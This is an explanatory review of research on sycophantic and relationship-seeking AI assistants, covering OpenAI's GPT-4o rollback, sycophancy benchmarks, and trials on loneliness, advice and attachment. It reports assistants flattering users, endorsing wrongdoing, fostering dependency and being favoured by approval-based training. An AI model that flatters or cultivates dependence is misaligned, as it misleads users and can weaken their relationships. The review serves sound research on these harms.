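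That version, GG, dated from late March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because it was better than its predecessor at maths, science and coding. So the withdrawal removed the worst of the sycophancy but left hundreds of millions of people with a milder form. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, was less validating, and some users found it cold.

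OpenAI first wrote, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a fuller account on 2 May, it suggested that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings had probably amplified the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams concluded they had given too much weight to the exchanges that users liked.

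This diagnosis is credible because it comes from people who could inspect the training. But OpenAI changed several things at once and has not published a comparison with a model trained the same way without the ratings. The episode is therefore consistent with the theory that training on approval causes sycophancy, but doesn't show that it did so here. It is stronger evidence that a sycophantic model can pass an A/B test based on approval, because users' liking for the model counts in its favour.

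The public backlash against HH, which test users had liked, came from a vocal minority. People who enjoy praise have little reason to object to it. Compliments that please someone in a side-by-side comparison may also start to annoy them within days.

### How sycophantic assistants are now

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), the best-known comparison with people, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. Participants also rated sycophantic replies as higher in quality, and training for approval teaches a model to produce the kind of replies people rate highly.

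*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 more models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chat products in September 2026. Each model gave users, on average, more considerations for their initial leaning than against it. The first few models released were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but there has been no significant trend since 2024. If approval training were making assistants steadily more sycophantic, measured sycophancy should have kept rising. Companies' efforts to reduce sycophancy may have offset the effect of approval training, or that effect may be weaker than critics suppose.

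Most tests of this kind reach models through an API, a connection meant for programmers, so they may not show what ordinary users see. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, put the same questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek through both the API and the consumer website. The websites were generally more sycophantic. In the most extreme case, the odds of a sycophantic reply were 7.56 times as high on the website, which would raise a 50% rate to 88%.

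DeepSeek was an exception when Klem and Peters described the same quarrel from each side and checked whether the model told both people that they had done nothing wrong. It did this for 82.3% of quarrels through the API but only 43% on its website. Companies may add instructions, safety filters and memory to their consumer products, and these can increase or reduce sycophancy. Some of what users experience as sycophancy may therefore come from the product built around the model. Similarly, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching description of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points across 14 models.

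Sycophancy scores also depend on what counts as sycophancy. If a man's friends have humiliated him for believing that the earth is flat, an assistant should tell him that it is round, but it can also be kind about the humiliation. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, object that many tests penalise such kindness too. They scored honesty and empathy separately over longer conversations with a simulated user who pushes back. The eight models they tested tended to give in under sustained pressure, or to become cold when instructed to put accuracy first. The team chose scenarios likely to provoke sycophancy, so the results don't show how often it occurs in everyday use.

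Leading models have clearly become more relationship-seeking, which is not true of sycophancy. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 test prompts to 100 leading models released between 2023 and 2025, and had GPT-4.1 score the replies from 1 to 10 for behaviour such as claiming feelings or showing personal investment in the user. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year (plausible range 0.69 to 1.21). They also built versions of Llama 3.1 with adjustable relationship-seeking, where 0 was the ordinary model and 1 was the strongest setting in their trial. The median 2025 model was as relationship-seeking as Llama at a setting of 0.28.

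Training on approval could have produced this increase, because people in the trial found relationship-seeking versions more engaging at first. But companies also make assistants warmer on purpose, and newer models differ from older ones in many other ways. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how each company trained its models, and most companies don't publish that.

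## Experiments comparing assistants with people, other activities and no help

A student who has just left home and spends 15 minutes with a chatbot will probably feel less lonely than if she had done nothing, and may feel as much better as if she had texted a stranger. After two weeks of these chats, she may be no less lonely than if she had kept a diary. Experiments support all three statements, which are compatible because each compares the chatbot with something different or measures loneliness after a different delay.

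### Relief after fifteen minutes

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, tested a claim they had heard from Replika's chief executive and investors, that people use the app because they are lonely and that it helps. They first searched about 3,200 conversations on Cleverbot, an older companion app, and roughly 5% contained a message expressing loneliness. In app-store reviews, loneliness came up in 19.5% of Replika's but 0.4% of ChatGPT's, and the Replika reviewers who mentioned it gave the app 4.73 stars on average, compared with 3.96 from the rest. The reviews suggest what people want from Replika but are poor evidence that they get it, since someone whom the app made lonelier may have deleted it without writing a review.

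For the main comparison, the researchers recruited 601 people in April 2023 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Participants spent 15 minutes chatting with a chatbot, chatting with another participant, using YouTube or doing nothing. Another group chatted with the same chatbot after being told it was a person, and the analysis included only the 37% of them who believed this. Everyone rated their loneliness before and after on a 100-point scale.

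| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatbot that participants took for a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot and the human partner brought almost the same relief, about 0.25 SD, and the team concluded that companions work "on par" with people. But the groups were small. A calculation from these results puts the plausible difference at up to six or seven points in either direction, as large as the whole effect. The chatbot's lead over YouTube was 3.7 points, with a plausible range from about −1 to 8. Only the difference between chatting and doing nothing is clear. The team had excluded about half the recruits for failing a confusing check question, but it found the same pattern when it included them.

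The human partner was also a stranger doing a paid task, and a friend might have helped more, though many ordinary conversations are lukewarm too. In *Can Chatbots Ever Provide More Social Connection Than Humans?* (2024), Folk, Yu and Dunn had 801 people share good news with a partner they believed to be either a chatbot or a human. How people felt afterwards depended on how supportive the replies were, not on whether they thought a chatbot or a human had written them. Across four such experiments, Folk found in *Is a good bot better than a mediocre human?* that a responsive chatbot was more rewarding than a less responsive human. This is a fair test of a single exchange, but it doesn't measure the practical help that even an unresponsive friend may give later.

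### Feeling heard

De Freitas's team tested what makes a chatbot comforting by giving 1,381 people one of three chatbots, all built on GPT-4 but with different instructions. Loneliness fell from 36.3 to 27.5 with a caring companion and from 35.8 to 33.7 with a formal assistant that offered no emotional replies. It didn't fall with a bot that handled grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion and declined everything else.

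Participants also rated how much the chatbot made them feel heard, meaning understood and treated with empathy and respect. The average ratings were 70.6, 24.9 and 11.5 out of 100. In the team's statistical analysis, feeling heard explained more of the difference in loneliness than the chatbot's competence did.

The team assigned participants to the chatbots at random, so this is good evidence that warm instructions help. The evidence that they help by making people feel heard is weaker, because participants rated feeling heard after the chat, at about the same time as their loneliness, and people who had cheered up may have rated everything more generously. The formal assistant was also colder than most products people use, showing the message "Processing your request, please wait" while it prepared a reply.

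In a further experiment with 713 people, the researchers asked about loneliness only after the chat, in case asking beforehand had affected the answers. Jessie's users scored 25.6, and users of the grammar-and-arithmetic bot scored 36.9. This rules out the earlier question as the explanation, although 15 minutes with a bot that refuses to chat is a weak comparison. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), the version published in the Journal of Consumer Research, adds evidence that neither distraction nor talking about oneself is enough to explain the relief. In particular, the companion reduced loneliness more than writing a journal did, according to Sasin's seminar summary of the same title.

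According to the same summary, the loneliest people gained the most. Part of that gain would probably have happened without a chatbot, since people who feel unusually lonely tend to return towards their normal level.

### A week of daily chats

In April 2024 the team ran a longer experiment with a version of Jessie that remembered earlier conversations. One group chatted with it for 15 minutes a day for a week and rated their loneliness before and after each chat. A control group rated their loneliness once a day without chatting. Of those who finished, 314 were in the chat group and 362 in the control group. Loneliness averaged 36.6 before a chat and 30.7 after it, a fall of 0.20 SD. It was lower after the chat than before it every day, with the largest drop on the first day.

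The relief doesn't seem to have lasted until the next day's chat, because Jessie's users didn't start their sessions consistently less lonely than the control group. They averaged 36.6 before chatting, while the control group averaged 37.1 on the second day, 35.0 on the third and 33.1 on the fifth. Loneliness gradually fell in both groups over the week, at least as fast in the control group. The researchers suggest that people may have experienced the daily questions themselves as a form of care.

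The team wrote in the draft's summary that a companion "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week". In the published summary, they changed this to "momentary reductions in loneliness after use", which fits the data better.

A rating taken minutes after a chat covers only one of the four questions to ask about a substitute, whether it brings immediate relief. That relief has some value. A man who lies awake feeling that nobody cares about him may get to sleep after a kind conversation, and he will be better off the next day for having slept. But researchers can learn little about his friendships from the rating, because he can feel better for a while even if they haven't improved.

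### A fellow student, a chatbot or a journal

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether daily relief adds up to less loneliness over time. They randomly assigned 296 first-semester students at a Canadian university to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. According to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, one group texted another first-year student they didn't know, a second texted a chatbot called Sam, and the third wrote one sentence a day in a journal. The team had designed Sam as an ideal friend who listens, validates feelings and checks in. Both texting groups only had to send one message a day, but Gizmodo reports that each exchanged about eight to ten on average.

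On day 15, only the students who had texted another student were less lonely on the UCLA scale than at the start. Sam's users did no better on loneliness than the journal writers, but they reported less negative mood, so Sam seems to have provided the same sort of comfort as Jessie.

De Freitas's team found that a chatbot beat a journal when people were asked how they felt straight after using one or the other. Li's team asked after two weeks and found that it didn't, and the difference in timing could explain the different results. Sam, the chatbot in Li's experiment, may still have had a small lasting benefit, because with roughly 100 students in each group the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 0.2 SD. But the journal group wrote only one sentence a day, which is close to doing nothing, and a chatbot built to be an ideal friend ought to beat that comfortably.

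In his 2026 review, De Freitas objects that the human pairs had met face to face before they started texting. Metko's summary of the study in the newsletter BrainPost also reports that they met first. The meeting could matter a good deal, because people who have met can picture each other, may see each other in a lecture, and could suggest lunch. Some of the benefit may come from the meeting or the prospect of a friendship, and the experiment can't separate these from the texting.

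The meeting is a real flaw if the question is whether a person's messages comfort people better than a chatbot's. It hardly matters for a university deciding what to offer lonely first-years, because introducing two students costs almost nothing and the chance to have lunch together is part of what a classmate offers. An experiment could settle the first question by introducing every student to a classmate and then having half of them text Sam instead.

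De Freitas also notes that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. If it didn't, a chatbot with that memory might do better.

Li suggests a different reason for the result. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to respond with empathy to a person. She thinks people may need to give support as well as receive it to feel that they matter. Her experiment didn't vary this, so it remains a hypothesis. Sam's extra empathy didn't reduce loneliness any further, which suggests that feeling heard may explain relief in the moment but not what makes people less lonely over weeks.

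The students' behaviour matched their questionnaire answers. They could keep using their Discord chat rooms for a week after the study, and the share who kept texting their human partner was more than double the share who kept texting Sam. In this study, students were more likely to return to the better option, but Sam had not been tuned to bring users back.

Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, compares chatbots to potato chips in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. She says a starving person who has only chips should eat them, but warns against letting chips replace better food. On this view, a chatbot's value depends on what else is available. First-year students live among thousands of people their own age, but Dunn says AI companions could be valuable to more isolated people, such as the elderly. She also says nobody yet knows whether they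 help the severely lonely.

Some evidence from older people is encouraging, but it is weak. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used an AI chatbot and reported a decline in loneliness. Without a comparison group, such a decline could also come from the attention of the people running the programme, or from natural improvement, since people tend to sign up when they feel at their worst.

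### Weeks of use against life as usual

Li's team found no harm from Sam. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano also found no harm on average from a companion chatbot. They randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day with the chatbot or on word games for 21 days, and the chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships. People who saw it as more humanlike did report that it had affected their dealings with family and friends more. But this perception wasn't randomly assigned, and people who wanted company more tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, so their wish for company could explain both the perception and the reported effect.

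A much larger trial had worse results. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of a sample of French adults (12,365 people in total, according to Osmonbekov) to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. By the end, the conversation group was lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the control group. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time in person with friends and family, although they rated their AI conversations as pleasant.

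The French participants liked the conversations, and ratings collected in the chat window would have looked good. The harm appeared only in their answers to questions about the rest of their lives. This matters for any company that trains on approval, because it could miss similar harm.

In *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), the researchers had set out the competing possibilities in advance. Conversations with AI might help people sort out their feelings or keep them dwelling on their problems, and might make it easier to see other people or replace seeing them. The results favour the more negative possibility in both cases. Participants were asked to have only a brief chat, which wouldn't use up the time for a dinner with friends. So if the chats caused people to eat dinner alone more often, they probably did so by changing what people felt like doing. Fréget told Osmonbekov that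 an AI conversation may sometimes reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving someone slightly less inclined to go out or call somebody.

One main reason for caution is that a statistically clear effect in this trial could still be very small for the average person. The team planned for 8,000 people to finish, enough to detect a difference of about 0.06 SD.

The other reason is that the control group had no daily task, while the conversation group had to talk about their experiences, feelings, goals or concerns every day for four weeks. Doing that might make some people gloomier even if they used a diary or talked to a relative instead. It is also different from choosing to open ChatGPT after a bad day. The trial is therefore good evidence against prescribing daily personal chats to everyone, but weaker evidence about people who already seek them out. To show that the AI was responsible,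 researchers would need to repeat the trial with a third group who confide in a person or a notebook.

Its size and its measures of daily life still make it the strongest randomised evidence so far that personal use of ordinary assistants can displace human company. Folk and Dunn's year-long survey also suggests this.

### Taking advice and rehearsing a conversation

*People readily follow personal advice from AI...* (Lennart Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 adults in the United Kingdom. Some had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted with it about lighter subjects such as hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75% of those who had received advice said they had followed it, but the advice group had no lasting gain in wellbeing over the control group.

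So people trusted the advice enough to act on it, but on average they were no better off for it. The control group also talked to GPT-4o, so the trial compares advice with small talk and can't show whether either is better than not using an assistant. Some good advice also takes longer than two or three weeks to help. Someone who retrains as a nurse, for example, will have more work and less money for a while.

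An assistant may do more good when it helps someone take one specific step towards another person. Maheshka, Folk and Dunn (2026) asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with AI, and the rest used AI for something unrelated. The Association for Psychological Science reports that those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. The rehearsal didn't affect how they rated the real conversation, even when it went differently, which is some evidence against the worry that a flattering assistant would give them false hopes. Dunn thinks the preparation helps because people work out how to begin.

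This is the opposite of displacement. Imagine a woman who has put off telling her brother that she can't keep lending him money. She is more likely to ring him if she spends the evening practising her first two sentences with a chatbot than if she spends it complaining about him, which may relieve her enough that she leaves it at that. The experiment had no group that rehearsed alone or with a friend, so the benefit may come from preparation in general. But many people wouldn't ask a friend, and an assistant is available late at night. The brother may also take the conversation badly, and it would take a longer study to find out whether such talks improve relationships.

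### Chatbots built for therapy

Some of the best results for conversational AI come from products designed to treat people. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) tested a chatbot called Therabot on 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Half got immediate access for four weeks, and the rest joined a waiting list. Depression symptoms fell by about half in the Therabot group. Compared with the waiting-list group, they improved by more than 0.8 SD for depression and about 0.8 SD for anxiety, several times the effects in most experiments with AI companions.

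Comparing a chatbot with a waiting list can make the chatbot look more effective than it is, because people who expect treatment soon may put off other ways of getting better. In Ukraine, Liana Spytska (2025) compared a chatbot called Friend with human therapists in a trial of 104 women with anxiety disorders living through the war. Anxiety fell by about a third with the chatbot and by nearly half with a therapist. A chatbot can therefore be far better than no help and still clearly worse than a therapist, but where there are no therapists, the comparison with no help is the relevant one.

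Products closer to companions have also done well. De Freitas cites a six-week trial in which college students who received a wellness-oriented AI companion improved in wellbeing and felt less lonely, compared with students who received no app. They also felt more connected to their university, the reverse of the French result. Both trials used a control group that did nothing special, so the type of control group can't explain the difference. The difference may arise because the students' app was built for wellbeing, while the French participants picked their own assistants, but the two groups also differed in age, country and instructions.

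PsyPost reports a trial with favourable results for Replika. The Replika group followed a detailed plan of conversations and psychological assessments, while the control students had access to counselling and took part in mental-health events. Some control students may never have seen a counsellor, and the Replika group may have benefited from having a plan to follow every week, which few ordinary users have.

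Therapy chatbots are weak evidence about assistants tuned for approval, because good therapy often involves things that a client doesn't welcome at the time. For example, a man who has had panic attacks in supermarkets might ask whether he should get his shopping delivered again. If the assistant tells him to be gentle with himself and order online, he will feel better at once and may well give a thumbs-up. But avoiding supermarkets tends to keep the fear going. A cognitive behavioural therapist would help him plan five minutes in a small shop, and he might leave that session annoyed. Therabot's developers trained it on conversations modelled on established therapies, had staff monitor its messages and judged it by users' symptoms after weeks. Training the same underlying model on thumbs-up ratings would push it towards recommending home delivery.

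A similar limit applies to Jessie and Sam, because researchers wrote their instructions to make them caring and earned nothing when people stayed longer. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that apps optimised for other purposes might not relieve loneliness in the same way. The French participants and Luettgau's participants used ordinary assistants of the kind companies train partly on people's preferences, so those two trials are a better guide to everyday use. But neither trial compared a more agreeable assistant with a less agreeable one, so the disappointing results could come from flattery, from talking to a machine at all, or from spending so much time on one's own problems.

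## Experiments that vary how warm or agreeable the assistant is

To test whether flattery itself does harm, researchers have to give every participant an assistant and vary only how it behaves. Four projects have done this, using instructions or direct adjustments to make the assistant behave in ways that training on approval or engagement may reward, such as siding with the user or acting like a friend. None of them used such training.

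### One conversation about a quarrel

Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford tested the effects of AI agreement in three experiments with 2,405 Americans, reported in the final version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Science, March 2026). In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Participants read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had supposedly done. They then wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel, and rated how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising.

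In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight turns. One version of the model endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial assistants do, and the other disapproved. Cheng's team asked for fairly minor, ambiguous conflicts, partly so that people might still change their minds.

| Effect of agreement compared with criticism, on a scale from 1 to 7 | Imagined quarrel, tone of reply varied | Imagined quarrel, supposed author varied | Own quarrel, live chat |
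|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own quarrels, probably because they already had firm views about them. In the live chats, agreement reduced willingness to make amends by about 10%. In messages to the other person, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement. This comparison was exploratory, but it is closer to real behaviour than a rating is.

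People liked the agreeable model better. In the live chats, they rated its replies 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to come back to it with similar questions. They also trusted it more. A company that chose between the two models by asking users would have picked the agreeable one, even though it left them less willing to apologise.

Agreement seems to matter more here than warmth. In one of the experiments with imagined quarrels, some replies had a friendly, human tone and others sounded like a machine, but tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Making an assistant sound colder without changing its advice would therefore probably not solve the problem. In the other experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People thought more highly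 of replies they believed a person had written, but agreement swayed them about as much either way, so telling users that they are talking to an AI offers little protection.

One reason may be that sycophancy is hard to spot. Stanford University (2026) reports that participants seemed unable to tell when a model was being too agreeable, and that the models rarely wrote outright that the user was right. One user asked whether it was wrong to have pretended for two years to be unemployed in front of a girlfriend. The model's reply, which sounds more like analysis than flattery, called this "unconventional" and traced it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship "beyond material or financial contribution". In the experiment that varied the supposed author, agreement had a stronger effect on people who thought the author was objective. The agreeable replies were also less likely to mention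 the other person's point of view.

The main weakness of these experiments is that they had no neutral version. Suppose people the assistant criticised rated their willingness to make amends at 4.9, and people it agreed with rated theirs at 4.4. If both groups would have said 4.9 without any chat, agreement lowered willingness and criticism had no effect. If they would have said 4.4, criticism raised it and agreement had no effect. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but found that people often read them as approval.

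An apology isn't always the better outcome. Nobody had judged who was at fault in the real quarrels, as a forum had for the imagined ones, and some of the people in the live chats must have been in the right. Someone who shouted at her brother for borrowing her car without asking and denting it may be better off if a model doesn't persuade her to apologise.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, report a supplementary experiment with 1,099 people that compared an agreeable assistant with a neutral one, a comparison missing from Cheng's experiments. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had used the agreeable assistant didn't blame the other person more or consider their perspective less than people who had used the neutral one. This suggests that criticism may explain much of the effect in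 Cheng's experiments, although blame is not the same as willingness to apologise. Cheng is also an author of the newer paper.

### Support that people expect from friends

The five main studies by Ibrahim and colleagues involved 3,075 American adults and took place between January and April 2026. All the assistants were versions of GPT-4o. The researchers instructed one version to agree with users and support their views. For a neutral version, they had the model draft a reply without this instruction and then remove any validating language. Two of the studies also included a challenging version, which questioned users' reasoning and offered counterarguments.

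In the first study, which involved no conversations, the researchers asked 228 people to describe a personal situation they wanted advice on and to rate how important several kinds of support would be. Some rated support from a person close to them, and others rated support from an AI. People wanted much more emotional support from a person than from an AI (a difference of 0.77 SD), and much more esteem support, meaning recognition of their strengths (0.64 SD). They wanted practical information about equally from both.

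In the second study, 391 people discussed their situation with either the agreeable or the neutral assistant. They rated the agreeable one higher on emotional support (by 0.54 SD) and esteem support (by 0.73 SD), the kinds of support that people mainly want from friends and family. It also made them more certain about what to do, but didn't give them significantly more information.

In the third study, 592 participants each named someone they would normally turn to, such as a friend or partner, and then talked to one of the two assistants. Those who talked to the agreeable assistant expected it to take more effort to make that person understand them (0.18 SD). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the situation enough (0.26 SD). Both effects were somewhat larger among participants who had named a friend or relative than in the whole sample.

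Feeling that one has talked enough can be good or bad. A man who has spent half an hour telling an assistant about a row with his manager may not bring it up at dinner. This might spare his wife a dull conversation, but she might also miss the chance to tell him he has been short with everyone lately. The study measured expectations, so it doesn't show whether anyone skipped such a conversation.

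### Three weeks of agreement

The fourth study tested whether these small effects build up. The researchers recruited a sample that matched the US census on age, gender and ethnicity, and analysed data from 1,364 people. They randomly assigned participants to the agreeable, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant had twelve conversations of at least seven turns each over three weeks.

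Participants chose from 16 topics, all involving something possibly unwise that they were considering or had already done, such as ending a friendship or neglecting their sleep. The researchers picked these topics because validation could do the most harm there. The results therefore help show how agreement affects people facing such dilemmas, but provide little evidence about people who mostly want help with practical tasks such as spreadsheets.

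| Outcome | Agreeable assistant compared with neutral assistant |
|---|---|
| Preference for close friends and family over the assistant as a source of advice | Smaller by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale (0.19 SD) |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 (0.20 SD lower) |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference (−0.03 SD) |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference (−0.08 SD) |
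| Intellectual humility | No significant difference (0.01 SD) |

By the end of the three weeks, users of the agreeable assistant were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from the people closest to them. The difference from the neutral group appeared early and persisted. The researchers linked this difference to feeling understood, finding the conversations helpful and feeling good afterwards, but not to feeling more certain.

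The fall in social satisfaction is the most worrying result because it concerns people's lives away from the assistant. The difference is small, at 0.19 points, equivalent to about one person in five answering a point lower on the scale and everyone else answering the same. The researchers registered the measure in advance but classed it as exploratory, so the result needs repeating.

Ibrahim and colleagues think the agreeable assistant made friends and family look worse by comparison. People in the neutral group rated the humans in their lives 0.56 points higher than the assistant on how understood they made them feel. In the agreeable group the gap was 0.13 points, and people with a smaller gap tended to be less satisfied with their social lives. That fits the explanation, but the researchers randomly assigned the assistant, not how understood people felt. Someone whose friends had let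 her down that week would probably rate them as less understanding and be less satisfied with her social life, whatever her assistant had told her.

Social time didn't change, so there is no sign that the assistant replaced time with other people. Three weeks may be too short for mild disappointment with friends to make people see them less. People may also complain a little more about their friends but keep seeing them. Fréget and colleagues found that French adults saw less of friends and family after a month of personal AI conversations, but they compared AI conversations with none. The two results are compatible if agreeable and neutral assistants take up equal amounts of people's social time.

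The group without an assistant could have helped to settle this, but its members took only the first and last surveys, so they gave no weekly answers. The article also gives no figures comparing this group with any of the three AI groups. So it is unclear whether the agreeable assistant lowered people's satisfaction with their social lives or the neutral one raised it. The second explanation is plausible. An analysis of the conversations found that the agreeable assistant's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others, so the neutral assistant may have left some people feeling more generous towards their friends.

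Participants who used the agreeable assistant felt better after their conversations than those who used the neutral or challenging one, and were more inclined to act on its advice. But their emotional wellbeing was no different over the three weeks. The effects on attitudes were not concentrated among people with weaker social ties or more trust in AI advice.

### Which version people choose

In the fifth study, 500 people chatted briefly with each of the three assistants, without being told which was which, and chose one to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% chose the agreeable assistant, compared with the third expected by chance. The paper's test statistic implies that neither of the others got more than about 25%.

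People who chose the agreeable assistant tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. People who preferred the challenging assistant were more likely to praise its objectivity.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that letting users choose an assistant's style is unlikely to be enough to prevent harm, because most will choose an agreeable one. But about 45% of participants chose a different style after only three turns with each assistant, and offering a choice would at least serve people like them.

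### Setting the dose of relationship-seeking

An assistant can please users by befriending them as well as by agreeing with them. Kirk and colleagues studied befriending in 3,534 UK adults, using a technique that let them adjust an assistant's friendliness by degrees.

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers wanted to find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to relationship-seeking. They assembled about 16,000 examples in which one reply to a prompt was relationship-seeking and the other avoided it. They then trained a single list of numbers, the steering vector, to make replies of the first kind more likely when added to the activations and less likely when subtracted. If *h* stands for the activations at one layer of the model, *v* for the vector and *λ* for the dose, the adjustment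 is:

new activations = *h* + *λv*

The researchers used the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 at five doses: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At zero, the model behaves as usual. At positive doses, it jokes, talks about itself, claims to have feelings and experiences, and shows a personal interest in the user. At negative doses, it is cold and formal.

The researchers steered the model rather than instructing it to be friendly, because users can undo an instruction by asking for something different. In simulated conversations, a request to "act more like a tool", or its opposite, shifted models that had only been instructed by about four points on a ten-point scale, but shifted the steered model by less than a quarter of a point. In a preliminary study, 297 people perceived more relationship-seeking as the steering grew stronger, and the model remained coherent.

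Increasing the vector's dose from −1.5 to 1.5, a slightly wider range than the trials used, also raised the model's score on sycophancy tests from 36.9% to 88.6%. The friendlier versions were therefore more sycophantic too, so the trials can't fully separate the two traits. The traits may be just as hard to separate in ordinary training, if making a model warmer also makes it more agreeable.

In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up for a five-to-ten-minute conversation every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five doses, to either personal topics or debates about UK policy, and to a model with or without memory of earlier chats. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had one session and answered further questions roughly a month later.

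### Fading appeal and growing attachment

At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference was only 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions had slipped and ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones had risen. People never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful.

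A company that asked people to compare the two kinds of assistant on the first day would greatly overestimate how much more engaging they would find the friendly one a month later. People found a moderate dose of around 0.5 most appealing, which isn't far above the median of 0.28 for models released in 2025. They found the strongest dose less appealing.

Attachment, by contrast, increased. Each Friday, participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, which the researchers call separation distress. On a 100-point scale, it was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions than with the relationship-avoiding ones. It rose in every group, by about 2 points a week on average, and faster with friendlier versions.

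Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose the model. Some may have been sorry to lose the study as well, since it paid them and 93% said they had enjoyed it. The approaching end of the study could explain why even users of the coldest versions grew sadder, but not the difference between the friendly and cold versions, because the study ended for everyone.

People felt less understood by the model as the weeks went on, whereas in a good friendship understanding would grow along with attachment. The decline was steeper with the friendlier versions, although people still felt considerably more understood by those versions on average. After four weeks, people who had used the friendlier versions also scored about 6 points higher out of 100 on their inclination to seek AI companionship in future. Among people who had only one session, the friendlier versions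 made no significant difference to this score a month later.

The researchers also tried to measure attachment through behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them leave at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye. Overall, 44% said goodbye. This may reflect politeness rather than attachment, since people are often polite to machines and the friendly versions didn't get significantly more goodbyes on average than the cold ones. Many users of the coldest version also said goodbye, and 15.8% of them felt worse about it afterwards, compared with no more than 3.5% at any other dose.

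After a month, users of relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions of the assistant did not differ measurably in emotional or social health. The difference in emotional health was 0.00 SD (plausible range −0.05 to 0.05), and the difference in social health, which covers loneliness and social ties, was 0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10). These ranges are narrow enough to make even a small average effect over four weeks unlikely. The relationship-seeking versions left people in a slightly better mood straight after each chat, but this benefit shrank over the month.

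The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. At the end of the month, the emotional health of people who discussed personal topics was 0.06 SD worse than that of people who debated policy, although the personal conversations had been more engaging at first.

### One extra case for every 23 people

The averages suggest that liking and wanting diverged. To see whether this happened within individuals, Kirk and colleagues estimated a trend for each person. They measured liking by ratings of how likeable and engaging the model was, and wanting by separation distress.

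| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting rose | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Wanting fell | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The researchers describe the 23.0% who wanted the model more while liking it less as showing signals of dependency. That label is rather strong, because the main analysis sorted people only by the direction of their trends, not their size. Someone whose liking fell from 70 to 69 and whose sadness rose from 40 to 41 would be grouped with someone who had come to dread the chats but was very distressed at the thought of losing them. Feeling sad on a Friday is also an indirect measure of wanting, and weaker evidence of dependency than a craving or a failed attempt to stop.

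The 23.0% covers all participants, including those who had a cold model or talked about policy, so it doesn't show how many people relationship-seeking affected. For that, the researchers calculated a "number needed to harm". Doctors use this figure to express how many people must take a drug for one additional person to suffer a side effect:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it)

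For every 23 people who switched from a relationship-avoiding model to a relationship-seeking one, one more would show the pattern because of the switch, a difference in risk of about 4.3 percentage points. Combined with the paper's odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that roughly 25% of people with a relationship-seeking model showed the pattern, compared with 21% of people with a relationship-avoiding one. About five of the 23 would therefore have shown it without switching.

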